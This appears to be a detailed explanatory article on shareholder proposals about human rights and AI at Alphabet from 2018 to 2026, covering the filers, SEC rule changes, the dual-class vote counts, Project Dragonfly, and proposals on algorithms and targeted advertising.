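# Shareholder proposals on human rights and AI at Alphabet by the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility and its allies

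## Who files the proposals and how votes at Alphabet are counted

Shareholders of Alphabet Inc., Google's parent company, meet each year to elect directors and vote on other business, including proposals from shareholders. Since 2018, members of the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR), a US coalition of faith-based and other investors who press companies on social and environmental issues, have used these meetings alongside allied investors to raise human rights and, increasingly, artificial intelligence (AI). These investors have asked for board oversight of human rights, assessments of Alphabet's algorithms and targeted advertising, and clearer governance of AI. The board has opposed their proposals, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold enough votes to defeat any shareholder proposal.

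The investors use shareholder proposals, which are requests that the company prints in its proxy statement and puts to a vote. Shareholders receive this statement before the annual meeting, and it lists every item on the ballot.

### ICCR and its allies

The Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR) was in its 49th year in June 2019 and had 300 member organisations with combined assets of more than $400 billion, according to its press release *Shareholders to Present Slate of Proposals at 6/19 Annual Meeting of Alphabet* (2019). Its members include faith communities, unions, pension funds, non-profit groups and asset managers with a social mandate. Institutional investors filed 11 of the 13 shareholder proposals on Alphabet's ballot that year. Only some of these investors were ICCR members, so an investor named in ICCR's publicity is not always a member. ICCR stressed that the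 investors had filed independently and had not coordinated their votes, which suggests that the coalition works loosely.

ICCR's Investor Alliance for Human Rights is a platform for investors who want to work together on companies' human rights records. In an undated Proxy Preview article, *Alphabet / Google Needs Board Oversight Committee On Human Rights*, two of the investors involved said the alliance had 170 members representing nearly $4 trillion. That sum covers all the assets the members manage, and their stake in Alphabet is far smaller. The article was about a proposal for a board committee on human rights, which four firms had filed together: Federated Hermes, NEI Investments, Robeco and The Sustainability Group of Loring, Wolcott & Coolidge.

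When several investors file a proposal together, one usually acts as lead filer. The lead filer submits the text and does most of the talking with the company, while the co-filers add their names and shares. Asset managers often file for a client. In 2026, for instance, Zevin Asset Management led a proposal on data privacy on behalf of two individuals, Denise and Gerald Bergman. The proposal also had co-filers, whose names Alphabet did not print but offered to supply on request.

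Filers may also publish an exempt solicitation, a letter in which they urge other shareholders to vote a certain way. Because they do not ask for authority to cast those shareholders' votes, SEC rules exempt them from most of the paperwork of a full proxy campaign.

### From filing to vote

Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, gives shareholders the right to have a proposal printed in a company's proxy statement. To qualify, a shareholder must have held at least $2,000 of the company's stock for three years, $15,000 for two or $25,000 for one. The proposal and its supporting statement may together run to 500 words, and they must arrive about four months before the anniversary of the previous proxy statement. The deadline for Alphabet's 2027 meeting is 25 December 2026.

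The company and the filer may then negotiate. A filer who gets a satisfactory commitment can withdraw the proposal, so only unsettled disputes reach the ballot. The company can also try to exclude the proposal on procedural grounds, such as a missed deadline, or because of its content, for example if it deals with ordinary business that belongs to management. Until November 2025, a company that wanted to exclude a proposal would normally send SEC staff a "no-action request". *SEC Division of Corporation Finance Announces Major Changes to Rule 14a-8* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that the company was asking staff to confirm that they would not recommend enforcement action over the omission.

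If the proposal reaches the ballot, Alphabet prints it with a statement of the board's reasons for recommending a vote against it. The board opposed all ten shareholder proposals on the 2026 ballot.

To pass, a proposal needs a majority of the voting power present at the meeting or represented by proxy. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against. If a shareholder holds stock through a broker and sends no instructions, the broker cannot vote on a shareholder proposal, and those shares are not counted in the vote. If a shareholder signs the proxy card but marks no choice, the shares are voted as the board recommends. These rules are from Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026).

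Even a majority vote would not normally bind the board. Alphabet is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware law gives the management of a company to its directors. A proposal that ordered them to act could conflict with that law, which is a ground for exclusion, so filers "request" a report or a policy. Attanayake (2026) notes in *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies* that companies can feel obliged to take such proposals seriously although they have no legal force.

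### Three classes of share

Alphabet has three classes of shares, which carry different numbers of votes. The table shows each class as of 6 April 2026, the record date that determines who may vote at that year's meeting.

| Class | Shares | Votes per share | Total votes | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 5,823,665,113 | 1 | 5,823,665,113 | 41.1% |
| Class B | 835,779,041 | 10 | 8,357,790,410 | 58.9% |
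| Class C | 5,456,336,540 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

If every Class A shareholder voted for a proposal and every Class B shareholder voted against it, the proposal would lose by about 2.5 billion votes. Alphabet's directors and executive officers hold 92.2% of the Class B shares, which, unlike Class A and Class C shares, do not trade on the stock market.

Page holds 389,051,160 Class B shares, which give him 27.4% of all votes. Brin holds 358,939,978 Class B shares and a small number of Class A shares, which give him 25.3%. Together they have 52.7% of the votes, enough to defeat a proposal without other shareholders' support. They own about 11% of the voting stock and a smaller share of the company as a whole, which also has nonvoting Class C shares.

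### Worked example: the equal-voting proposal

One recurring proposal seeks to change this structure. NorthStar Asset Management had filed it by 2019, under the title "Give Each Share an Equal Vote". In 2026 NorthStar's pension plan, as lead filer, and Mercy Investment Services, as co-filer, asked the board to take all practicable steps towards one vote per share. They suggested a phase-out within seven years or another period that the board could justify.

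The filers' case is about accountability. They argue that Alphabet takes money from public investors but denies them an equal voice, and they point out that the creation of non-voting Class C shares passed mainly because of insiders' ten-vote shares, despite opposition from other shareholders. The board replied that the structure protects management from short-term pressure and lets it take large risks, including in its work on AI. It also pointed to its independent chair and majority of independent directors. Alphabet's commercial success is consistent with the board's argument but doesn't prove that unequal votes caused it. The independent directors don't fully answer the filers' objection either, because Page and Brin have enough votes to decide who sits on the board.

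The proposal received 3,847,324,128 votes for, 8,502,953,219 against and 20,150,717 abstentions. Support as voted, which is the votes for divided by the total of all three, was 31.1%, up slightly from 30.6% in 2025. Page's shares carry 3,890,511,600 votes, more than the total cast for the proposal.

What did the other shareholders think? Alphabet does not publish results by class, so outsiders have to estimate. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis from a vendor of company-filings data, uses the common method, which is to assume that holders of Class B cast every one of their votes against the proposal. Subtracting those votes from the total leaves an estimate of how many votes Class A shareholders cast:

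12,370,428,064 − 8,357,790,410 = 4,012,637,654

The 3,847,324,128 votes in favour are 95.9% of that remainder, and this percentage is the estimated outside support. The proposal's filers made a similar calculation for the 2025 vote and got 98%.

The 95.9% figure is an upper bound, so the method is not conservative for a shareholder proposal, although the vendor describes it that way. The true figure is lower if some Class B shares did not vote, because more of the votes against must then have come from Class A. It is also lower if some Class B shares voted in favour, because fewer of the votes for then came from Class A.

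The estimate of support among Class A votes depends mostly on the 65.4 million Class B shares that do not belong to directors or officers. Support was about 82% if none of those shares were voted, and about 80% if all were voted in favour. The exact figure is therefore uncertain, but a large majority of the Class A votes cast supported equal voting unless Page, Brin or the other insiders broke with the board's recommendation. Many Class A shares were not voted, so the votes in favour represent at most 66% of the class.

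Even after a majority vote, Alphabet would have had to amend its charter to change the votes attached to its shares. Under Delaware law, the board must propose such an amendment. Holders of a class whose special rights the amendment would remove also vote on it separately, so Class B holders could block the change a second time.

### When a proposal may come back

A proposal that loses can return the next year only if it drew enough support. Under Rule 14a-8, a company may leave out a proposal if shareholders have voted on substantially the same subject in the past five years, and the latest vote took place within the past three years and fell below a set level of support. This level, called the resubmission threshold, rises with the number of times shareholders have voted on the subject.

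SEC staff count only votes for and against, and leaving out abstentions makes little difference at Alphabet. Class B shares make a large difference because the rule has no exception for companies with unequal votes. The founders' votes against a proposal therefore make it more likely to be excluded as well as defeated. The last column below shows the estimated outside support needed to meet each threshold, based on turnout in the 2026 vote on equal voting.

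| Votes on the subject in the past five years | Support needed in the latest vote | Estimated outside support needed |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | about 15% |
| Two | 15% | about 46% |
| Three or more | 25% | about 77% |

A subject that has come up three times therefore needs more than three quarters of outside votes to stay on the ballot. Equal voting meets that threshold, but most subjects would not. For example, a proposal on the data used in AI took 12.3% in 2025 and 12.2% in 2026, below the 15% required after two votes. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* lists it among the proposals that qualify to return, but on these numbers Alphabet could leave it off the ballot.

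### The SEC steps back

On 17 November 2025, as filers were preparing for the 2026 meeting, SEC staff announced that they would stop answering almost all no-action requests for the season running to 30 September 2026. They cited limited resources and time after a long government shutdown, according to Deloitte's *SEC Releases Statement Related to Exclusion of Shareholder Proposals Under Rule 14a-8* (2025). A company could still get a letter of no objection if it declared, without qualification, that it had a reasonable basis for leaving a proposal out. Staff would rely on that declaration alone, without examining the reasoning behind it.

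SEC staff still answered one kind of request from companies, those claiming that a proposal was improper under state law. The SEC had long treated non-binding proposals as generally proper. According to a critical commentary by SHARE, a Canadian investor group that files proposals at Alphabet, SEC chairman Paul Atkins had recently argued that such proposals have no basis in Delaware law and suggested that Delaware companies ask staff for relief on that ground. No company did so that season. On 14 August 2026, staff ended this exception and stopped answering requests of any kind, according to the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance’s Role* (2026). Companies must still notify the SEC when they exclude a proposal.

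Filers who object to an exclusion now have to go to court. Shareholders had brought fewer than 30 such lawsuits in the previous 50 years, and then five in a single month, according to Jones Day's *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following the SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process* (2026). In July 2026, according to ESG Dive, Atkins counted six lawsuits, a small fraction of the number of proposals that companies had excluded, and concluded that staff need not intervene between companies and filers. But suing is expensive, so a filer who doesn't sue has not necessarily accepted the exclusion. At Alphabet, the number of shareholder proposals in the proxy statement fell from twelve in 2025 to ten in 2026. The new policy may not have caused the drop, since filers also withdraw proposals or choose not to repeat them.

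On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8 and leave shareholder proposals to state law and companies' own governing documents. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) argues mainly that the rule exceeds the powers Congress gave the agency, and also that it has held back the development of state law. ICCR is among the groups that submitted evidence against the plan. *Lobby Day* (McRitchie, 2026), a set of talking points by a shareholder advocate, objects that the SEC estimated savings of $39.6 million a year, roughly $49,000 per proposal, but put no value on any benefit of the rule. Comments closed on 20 November, and McRitchie expects that a final vote could come before the 2027 season.

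Filers at Alphabet therefore face their December deadline without knowing whether the rule will still exist in the spring. Without it, the company's bylaws would still allow a shareholder to raise a proposal at the 2027 meeting, with notice between 5 February and 7 March, but Alphabet would not have to include it in its proxy statement. The SEC also wants to let management vote the proxies it holds against such a proposal, unless the shareholders who gave those proxies tick a box to forbid it. The founders' votes would still decide the outcome, but filers could lose their place in the proxy statement, the board's written reply, and a vote count that reflects what other shareholders think.

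## Project Dragonfly and the proposed human rights committee, 2018 to 2021

Project Dragonfly was Google's code name for a planned search engine for China that would comply with the country's censorship laws. Google had announced in March 2010 that it would stop censoring its Chinese search site and redirect users to an uncensored one, so Dragonfly would have reversed a position it had held for eight years. Employees, US senators and human rights groups protested, and investors raised the issue at Alphabet's annual meeting in June 2019. A year later, a larger group of investors asked for a board committee responsible for human rights across the whole company.

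### How Dragonfly became public

The Intercept, a news site, revealed the project in August 2018 and reported that the search engine would blacklist websites and search terms on subjects such as democracy, religion and peaceful protest. Azzad Asset Management's *Shareholder proposal for 2019 annual meeting* (2018), a letter the investment firm sent to Alphabet that December, also warns that if Google tied searches to phone numbers, the Chinese government could trace a query to a person. Azzad conceded that China would monitor its people online with or without Google, but argued that Google's technology could yield information the government could not get on its own.

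Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, confirmed that the company was considering a censored search product. He acknowledged "internal efforts" in testimony to Congress in December 2018 but gave no details. By then 1,400 employees had signed a letter of protest and some had resigned. Former employees said that senior managers had kept Google's security and privacy teams out of key meetings and had tried to sideline a privacy review.

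By April 2019, Google said the work had stopped. In Alphabet's *Notice of 2019 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2019), the board told shareholders that there were currently "no plans to launch Search in China", that nobody was working on such a project and that its team had moved to other work. The board did not rule out a return, but it repeated Pichai's assurance to Congress that Google would proceed openly and consult widely if it ever took up the work again.

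Open MIC, a non-profit that organises shareholder campaigns at technology and media companies, reported in its press release *Employees and Shareholders Join Forces at Alphabet Annual Meeting* (2019) that employees and shareholders still feared that work on Dragonfly had not fully stopped. The campaign group SumOfUs said it believed that Google was still developing the search engine. Neither group offered evidence in those statements. By May 2020, even investors campaigning against Alphabet's board described Dragonfly as "now-dormant".

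### The 2019 proposals

Alphabet's 2019 proxy statement does not name the filers, but those behind the proposals on Dragonfly and on societal risk identified themselves in letters and press releases.

Azzad was the lead filer of Proposal 14, which it developed with Open MIC. The other filers were institutions and individuals, and the group represented more than $3 billion in assets. ICCR publicised the proposal before the meeting but did not identify Azzad as one of its members. Azzad had addressed its filing letter to David Drummond, Alphabet's corporate secretary. The proposal quoted his 2010 statement that "it is good for our business to push for free expression."

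The filers asked Alphabet to publish a human rights impact assessment of censored search in China by 30 October 2019. Such an assessment covers how a company's products or operations affect people's human rights and what the company should do about it. The filers recommended that Alphabet refer to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a 2011 framework under which companies should identify, prevent and remedy harm to human rights. They also pointed out that Google had already promised human rights due diligence as a member of the Global Network Initiative (GNI), whose member companies commit to protect free expression and privacy.

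The board replied, in effect, that there was nothing to assess. It added that Google would carry out due diligence and consult its GNI partners before launching any new search product. Two points remained in dispute. Open MIC wanted the due diligence to take place while a product was in development, not afterwards. The filers also wanted to read the results, which the board did not promise to publish.

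A Google employee presented the proposal at the meeting, with a statement from an anonymous colleague who had grown up in China and feared that their work would be used for oppression. Page and Brin did not attend, and Pichai answered no questions, according to Packt Hub, a technology news site.

In Proposal 10, SumOfUs used Dragonfly to support a different request, that the board hire advisers to study "strategic alternatives" for Alphabet and let a committee of independent directors evaluate them. The options included merging Class A and Class B shares and selling all or most of the company's assets. SumOfUs listed the allegations about Chinese censorship, without naming Dragonfly, among the signs that Alphabet might be too large and complex to manage, along with antitrust fines, data leaks and the employee walkout over sexual harassment. The board replied that it already reviewed strategic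 alternatives and did not favour any particular size of company. The proposal was a poor remedy for Dragonfly, since whoever owned Google Search after a break-up could still have taken it back to China.

Loring, Wolcott & Coolidge, a Boston investment adviser, filed Proposal 6, which asked for a "Societal Risk Oversight Committee" of independent directors with relevant experience. The committee would review how Alphabet's products might affect society, beyond what the law required, and advise on strategic decisions. Its charter would be public, and the filers suggested an outside advisory board that could include ethicists, civil liberties experts and representatives elected by workers.

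Loring, Wolcott & Coolidge's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2019) cited the censored search engine as one of several controversies but took no position on it. The firm wanted to make sure that the board considered such questions at all. The notice also cited an outside council on AI ethics that Google announced in March 2019 and disbanded less than two weeks later, after a controversy over the council's members. It added that Google's AI Principles, a set of commitments on how the company develops and uses AI, did not appear to cover other Alphabet companies such as Waymo, which makes driverless cars.

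The board answered that a new committee would duplicate the work of its existing committees, which already considered the effects of Alphabet's products on society. Its audit committee, for example, had discussed content quality and election interference.

The votes below are from Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2019), the filing in which the company reported the results.

| 2019 proposal | For | Against | Abstain | Support as voted | Estimated outside support |
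|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6: societal risk committee | 57,757,560 | 598,089,219 | 3,853,935 | 8.8% | about 30% |
| 10: strategic alternatives | 3,098,848 | 654,073,005 | 2,528,861 | 0.5% | about 2% |
| 14: impact assessment of search in China | 14,201,226 | 638,898,701 | 6,600,787 | 2.2% | about 7% |

The last column again counts every Class B vote, 465,442,840 in 2019, as a vote against. The estimates are slightly too high. The method gives 102% for that year's equal-voting proposal, so at least a few Class B votes must have been cast another way or not cast at all.

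The proposal for a committee drew four times as many votes as the proposal for an assessment of search in China. Some investors may have thought an assessment was pointless after Alphabet said it had dropped the project, while the case for a committee did not depend on any one product. The totals are not enough to confirm this, because investors do not have to give reasons for their votes.

### The 2020 request for a human rights committee

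In November 2019 more than 80 institutional investors, with nearly $10 trillion in assets under management and advice, wrote privately to Alphabet to ask for a dialogue about human rights. Alphabet refused, according to Loring, Wolcott & Coolidge's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* of May 2020. Loring, Wolcott & Coolidge then filed another shareholder proposal with three other lead filers: NEI Investments of Canada, Robeco of the Netherlands and the British investment manager Hermes, part of Federated Hermes. They called the effort a priority of ICCR's Investor Alliance for Human Rights.

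The co-filers included Aviva Investors, AXA Investment Managers, the Church Commissioners for England, the Church of England Pensions Board and the Danish pension fund MP Pension. ICCR's *Human Rights Risk Committee of the Board*, an entry in the coalition's database of proposals, also lists Boston Common Asset Management and the Sisters of St. Dominic of Caldwell, New Jersey. The entry does not show which filers were ICCR members.

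The filers asked for a "Human Rights Risk Oversight Committee" of the board, again composed of independent directors with relevant experience. They gave it three duties:

- to keep under review how Alphabet manages the effects of its products and services on human rights, beyond legal and regulatory matters;
- to oversee how far the company meets its international human rights responsibilities;
- to offer guidance on strategic decisions.

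The remaining requests were optional, leaving the board to decide whether to set up an advisory body of independent experts, publish a charter for the committee and have the committee issue periodic reports. In 2019 the filers had requested the public charter outright.

The new proposal was also based on the UN Guiding Principles, a firmer standard than "societal risk", which has no agreed definition. Under the principles, a company should have a policy commitment to respect human rights, a due diligence process to find and address harm, and a way to remedy harm that it causes or contributes to. The filers argued that Alphabet fell short on these points.

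Their supporting statement does not mention Dragonfly and instead cites two risks closer to Alphabet's everyday business. One was surveillance through the mass collection of personal data, which the filers thought was a growing risk as the company moved into health, location and financial data. The other was harm from algorithms that choose what users see, which the filers said could reinforce discrimination or spread disinformation, hate speech and incitement to violence. Dragonfly appears only in the longer letter of May 2020, as one controversy among several, so the board could no longer answer, as it had to Azzad, that the project had ended.

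The filers described existing oversight as a "patchwork". Google had a code of conduct for its own operations and another for its suppliers, the audit committee oversaw data privacy, and the board had said in 2019 that it monitored the company's effects on society. But Alphabet had made no human rights commitment that covered all its businesses, and the filers believed these arrangements left gaps.

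#### The board's reply and the filers' rebuttal

The board's opposing statement in Alphabet's final proxy statement (*DEF 14A*, 2020) was longer and more specific than its 2019 reply. The board said that Google was committed to upholding the UN Guiding Principles, that senior managers updated the board on human rights every quarter, and that reviews under the AI Principles could include human rights impact assessments. It cited an assessment that Google had commissioned in 2019 for a tool that recognises celebrities' faces, and said the findings had shaped the tool and the rules for its use. The board again concluded that a separate committee would duplicate existing work and bring no added benefit.

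The celebrity assessment supports arguments on both sides. It is evidence that Google was willing to study a sensitive product and publish at least a summary, which is close to what Azzad had asked for China. But Google chose which product to assess. The filers welcomed the study, noted that it covered only one technology, and asked Alphabet to start from the most serious risks across its business.

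In their letter, the filers went through the board's statement almost line by line. Their strongest point was that the statement began "Across Google", and a policy for Google did not bind Alphabet's other companies, such as Waymo or the health research firm Verily. They also found the board's role passive. Managers sent it updates, but Alphabet had not explained who in senior management was responsible for human rights or when a problem would be referred to the directors. The filers doubted that the audit committee had the time or expertise for the subject on top of its financial work.

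The board had shown that human rights came up at its meetings, but not that any committee had a duty to deal with them. A new committee might not have fixed this, because its members would have come from a board that the filers thought lacked human rights expertise, and the founders had enough votes to decide who sat on that board.

*Human Rights on the Ballot at Google* (Saldanha, 2020) reported that ISS and Glass Lewis, the two main proxy advisers, both backed the proposed committee. Proxy advisers are firms that recommend to investors how to vote.

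### An expert director and government takedown requests

Another proposal on the 2020 ballot, Proposal 13, asked the board to nominate at least one independent director with widely recognised experience in human or civil rights. The supporting statement cited hate speech on YouTube, the Christchurch terrorist attack and a $170 million fine over children's privacy. The board replied that it weighed many qualities in a candidate, including such experience, and did not want to single one out.

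A revised proposal for 2021 added material on racism on YouTube and on police searches for everyone who had typed a given keyword into Google. Arjuna Capital led the filing and the Sisters of St. Francis of Dubuque co-filed, according to ICCR's *Human/Civil Rights Expert on Board*.

Azzad also returned in 2020, again with support from Open MIC, and widened its concern about censorship from China to all governments. In Proposal 10, it asked for a report on whether Alphabet could publish, country by country, the search terms and sites it removed or demoted at governments' request. Its main example was Russia, which had made 175 requests covering more than 160,000 web addresses. Google had complied with about 80% of them.

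The board pointed to Google's Transparency Report, which had given the number of government requests since 2010, and to Lumen, a Harvard project that publishes some removal requests in full. Azzad objected that numbers do not show what has been removed. Lumen partly meets that objection, but Google linked to its records only where the law allowed, and the gaps may be widest in the countries that most worried Azzad. Open MIC's *Shareholders Want to Know What Exactly Google is Censoring to Appease Governments* (2020) cites the precedent of Netflix, which had just named nine films and series that it had removed at governments' request. Google would have had to list far more items, which may be why Azzad asked only for a feasibility study.

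### The 2020 votes

Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2020) gives these results for the meeting of 3 June.

| 2020 proposal | For | Against | Abstain | Support as voted | Estimated outside support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7: human rights committee | 102,370,946 | 527,163,729 | 2,196,655 | 16.2% | 51–62% |
| 10: takedown requests | 72,012,185 | 557,546,479 | 2,172,666 | 11.4% | 36–43% |
| 13: human rights expert | 56,739,398 | 573,507,854 | 1,484,078 | 9.0% | 28–34% |

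The estimates of outside support are rougher than those for 2019. The higher figure in each range is based on the 2019 number of Class B shares and the assumption, as before, that their holders cast every vote against the proposal. But the equal-voting proposal drew only 431,188,435 votes against in 2020, some 34 million fewer than Class B holders could have cast. The lower figures are based on the assumption that those 34 million votes were not cast at all, which seems more likely than Class B holders voting to give up their own privileges. On that assumption, about half of the outside votes supported the proposal for a human rights committee.

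The proposal for a human rights committee received 77% more votes than its 2019 predecessor. The proxy advisers' backing, the larger group of filers and the new focus on human rights may each have contributed to the increase, but the vote totals are not enough to determine how much each one did.

### Human rights in the audit committee's charter

Within about a year of opposing the new committee, the board gave its existing audit committee formal responsibility for human rights. Alphabet (2021) announced the change in the chair's letter at the front of that year's proxy statement. The board had amended the audit committee's charter and renamed the committee the Audit and Compliance Committee. The letter describes "increased oversight" of strategy and financial reporting, competition, "civil and human rights", and sustainability. The committee kept its existing responsibility for data privacy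 and security.

The chair said only that the amendment was made "this past year". It must have come after 24 April 2020, the date of the proxy statement in which the board opposed the committee, and before the 2021 statement appeared. It was probably made in 2020, after the June vote.

The filers got part of what they wanted. A named committee now had human rights in its charter, whereas the board could previously cite only its general responsibility for risk. But the filers had considered this committee too busy and not expert enough for the task, and human rights was one item on a lengthening list. The announcement did not mention an expert advisory body or periodic reports. The board removed the human rights wording from the charter in 2025.

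The chair presented the amendment as part of a commitment to accountability and long-term value, and did not attribute it to any shareholder proposal. The evidence that the filers influenced it is circumstantial. The amendment came soon after about half of the outside votes had favoured a human rights committee, and its phrase "civil and human rights" resembles the language of the proposal for an expert director. In the same year the board also introduced majority voting in director elections, which shareholders had proposed and the board had opposed in 2020. On the eve of the meeting, Saldanha had argued that a defeated proposal can still influence a board if enough minority shareholders support it.

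Alphabet also faced other pressure to strengthen its oversight, however. Employees had been protesting since 2018, regulators were fining the company over privacy, and Ranking Digital Rights, a group that rates technology companies, had criticised Google's oversight of human rights for three years running. The board also added competition and sustainability to the charter, which suggests it was revising the committee's role more widely. The proposals probably helped to get human rights added, but the board has not publicly confirmed this.

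## Proposals for assessments of algorithms and targeted advertising, 2021 to 2025

After the audit committee took on responsibility for human rights, investors turned to the systems that decide what Google's users see. Some asked Alphabet to publish more about its algorithms, and others asked for an outside expert to study the effects of targeted advertising, which brings in most of the company's revenue. Shareholders voted on the algorithm proposals in 2022 and 2023, and on the advertising proposals in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

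### Disclosure about algorithms

Trillium, a US investment firm, led the proposals on algorithms. One of its own funds filed in 2022, and in 2023 the firm filed on behalf of a John Hancock fund. In the text printed in Alphabet (2022), the filers asked for "more quantitative and qualitative information on its algorithmic systems". They let management choose what to disclose, but suggested error rates, how Alphabet targets and delivers ads, and how its systems affect users' speech and experiences.

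The filers cited a 2021 investigation by The Markup, a technology news site, which found that Google Ads blocked advertisers from using 83.9% of social and racial justice terms. They also cited a New Zealand inquiry's finding that YouTube had helped to radicalise the Christchurch attacker. Lawmakers in Washington and Brussels were drafting rules on algorithms, and the filers wanted Alphabet to act before the law required it to.

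The board replied that Alphabet already explained how Search and YouTube work and published its advertising policies. It said that "numerous studies" had found its algorithms reliable, but named none of them. Its main objection was that further detail could expose trade secrets and help people manipulate search rankings or get around protections. In Alphabet's *2023 Proxy Statement* (2023), the board added that transparency is safe when it explains an algorithm's purpose in general terms. Publishing the signals used to rank websites does create a risk of manipulation, but there is much less risk in publishing error rates or overall figures on who sees which ads, and the filers had let management choose what to publish.

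Trillium, which filed the 2022 proposal, reported in *Alphabet, Inc* (2022) that by its own count the proposal won 19% of the vote and 56% of outside shareholders' votes. A year later it received 2,177,846,989 votes for, 10,618,493,044 against and 35,445,403 abstentions, according to Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023). That was 17.0% of the vote, and estimated support among outside shareholders was 52% to 55%. The lower estimate uses the number of Class B shares in April 2024, which was probably a little smaller than in 2023. The higher estimate treats every vote against the 2023 equal-voting proposal as a Class B vote. Trillium's proposal was not on the ballot in 2024.

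### Misinformation, data centres and conflict areas

In 2022 Loring, Wolcott & Coolidge, NEI Investments and Robeco, which had all led the human rights committee proposal, requested an independent human rights impact assessment of Alphabet's policies on misinformation. The proposal won 23.09%, according to *Misinformation and Disinformation at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, an entry in the database of the investor network PRI. In 2022 and 2023 the campaign group SumOfUs, filing for the individual shareholder Mari Mennel-Bell, asked for a report on data centres in countries with poor human rights records. Google had already commissioned an assessment of its planned cloud region in Saudi Arabia but had not published it, so the two sides disagreed mainly about disclosure. Support fell from 17.06% in 2022, according to the digital rights group Access Now, to 13.0% in 2023. A 2025 proposal, whose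 text appears in PRI's database, asked for an independent report on how Alphabet checks whether customers' use of its products for surveillance, censorship or military purposes in conflict areas contributes to human rights harm. It won 4.5%.

### From FLoC to all targeted advertising

The campaign on advertising began with one technology, Federated Learning of Cohorts (FLoC), which Google planned to use in place of third-party cookies. These cookies are small files that let other companies follow people from site to site. Under FLoC, the Chrome browser would have grouped people with similar browsing habits and let advertisers target those groups.

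SHARE, the Canadian investor group, began discussing targeted advertising with Alphabet in 2021. For the 2022 meeting, CommonSpirit Health and the United Church of Canada Pension Plan, represented by SHARE, asked for a human rights impact assessment of FLoC. The Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Alphabet Inc. (GOOGL) 2022 Shareholder Proposals* (2022) lists their proposal among nine filings. In January 2022 Google dropped FLoC in favour of another system, Topics API, and the filers withdrew the proposal. FLoC had been widely criticised over privacy, so the proposal was at most one reason for Google's decision. The filers had met the company three times, but SHARE's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2025) reports that, to their knowledge, Alphabet never carried out the assessment.

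As with Dragonfly, the company had dropped the product that the filers wanted to examine. Their next proposal covered all of Google's targeted advertising, whatever technology it used. They asked for an independent assessment of its "actual and potential human rights impacts", to be published on Alphabet's website by June of the following year. Alphabet could leave out confidential information and anything relevant to litigation. The 2024 version added the words "artificial intelligence-driven", although the filers had already written about algorithms in 2023. Alphabet printed both versions even though they "direct" the board to act, whereas most filers only request action.

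Alphabet refused to meet the filers about the proposal in 2023 and 2024, according to SHARE. The filers wrote again in December 2024, this time with more than 30 institutional investors who managed over $1.5 trillion. Alphabet answered that it was "unable to accommodate your request for engagement at this time". The filers had still not met the company about the proposal when SHARE published its letter in April 2025.

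### How ad delivery can discriminate

An advertiser can discriminate openly, for example by excluding women from the audience for a job advert. Automated ad delivery can produce a similar result without any such instruction. The advertiser supplies an ad and a broad audience, and the system selects who in that audience sees it, partly by using past behaviour to predict who will click. If one group has clicked on a certain kind of ad more often, the system may show that group more of those ads, even without data on anyone's race or sex.

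SHARE cites a 2013 study of Google's AdSense by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney. She searched for 2,184 personal names on two websites that carried Google's ads and recorded the ads that came up. Many were for a company selling public records, and some of these suggested that the person had been arrested. On the site with more of these ads, names given mostly to Black babies were 25% more likely to bring up an ad suggesting an arrest. The ads appeared whether or not the company had an arrest record for anyone of that name.

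The company told Sweeney that it had given Google the same wording for groups of surnames, without regard to first names. One possible explanation is that users clicked on the arrest wording more often when it appeared beside Black-sounding names, and Google's system learned to show it there more often. Sweeney could not confirm this from outside Google. Her study is too old to show how Google's ads work now, but it shows why an investor might want an assessor with access to Google's own data.

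### What an assessment involves

The UN Guiding Principles describe human rights due diligence as a process that starts with an assessment and continues with action, monitoring and disclosure. The filers did not prescribe a method. For Google's advertising, the process might run as follows:

1. **Assess the effects.** The assessor works out whose rights the ad system could harm, and how. This could mean running the same job advert many times, comparing the people who saw it with the people who were eligible to see it, and interviewing those affected.
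2. **Act on the findings.** If men see the advert far more often than women, Google could change what the system optimises for in job adverts.
3. **Track the response.** Google repeats the test to find out whether the gap has closed.
4. **Communicate.** Google publishes what it found and what it did.

The proposal covered only an assessment and its publication, so Alphabet could have published the assessment without changing anything else. Anders Schelde, chief investment officer of the Danish pension fund AkademikerPension, called an assessment "the first step in this process" when he presented the proposal as Proposal Number 12 at the 2025 annual meeting (Schelde, 2025).

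Large technology companies had published similar assessments before. Google had published a summary of its assessment of the celebrity recognition tool, and the filers argued that an ad system affecting billions of people deserved at least as much scrutiny. SHARE also pointed to Microsoft, which in 2023 published an assessment of cloud and AI technologies licensed to US police after shareholders asked for one. Meta had commissioned assessments of its effects in particular countries, and Amazon's Twitch had published one of its streaming platform. None of these was mainly about advertising, and assessing Google's whole ad business would have been a much larger job than assessing a face recognition tool.

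### The business case

The filers presented the assessment as a way to protect Alphabet's main source of income. Advertising brought in $224 billion in 2022, about 80% of revenue, according to the proposal in Alphabet's *Notice of 2024 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2024). By 2024 advertising revenue had grown to more than $264 billion, but its share of total revenue had fallen to just over 75%.

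They expected the main financial threat to come from regulators. The European Union's Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, which for Alphabet would have been about $21 billion in 2024. SHARE also cited the €310 million fine that Ireland's data protection authority had imposed on LinkedIn over targeted advertising. In SHARE's *Alphabet urged to address AI-related risks of targeted ads* (2025), Alan Hall of the United Church of Canada added the moral argument that human dignity should not be sacrificed for returns.

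Some of the legal arguments were weaker. The 2024 proposal said that the EU's AI Act would treat activities relating to targeted advertising as high-risk, but the final law does so only for systems that place targeted job adverts. SHARE's letter also lists antitrust cases over Google's advertising technology. Those cases could cost Alphabet a great deal, but they concern competition, and a human rights assessment would have done little to prevent them.

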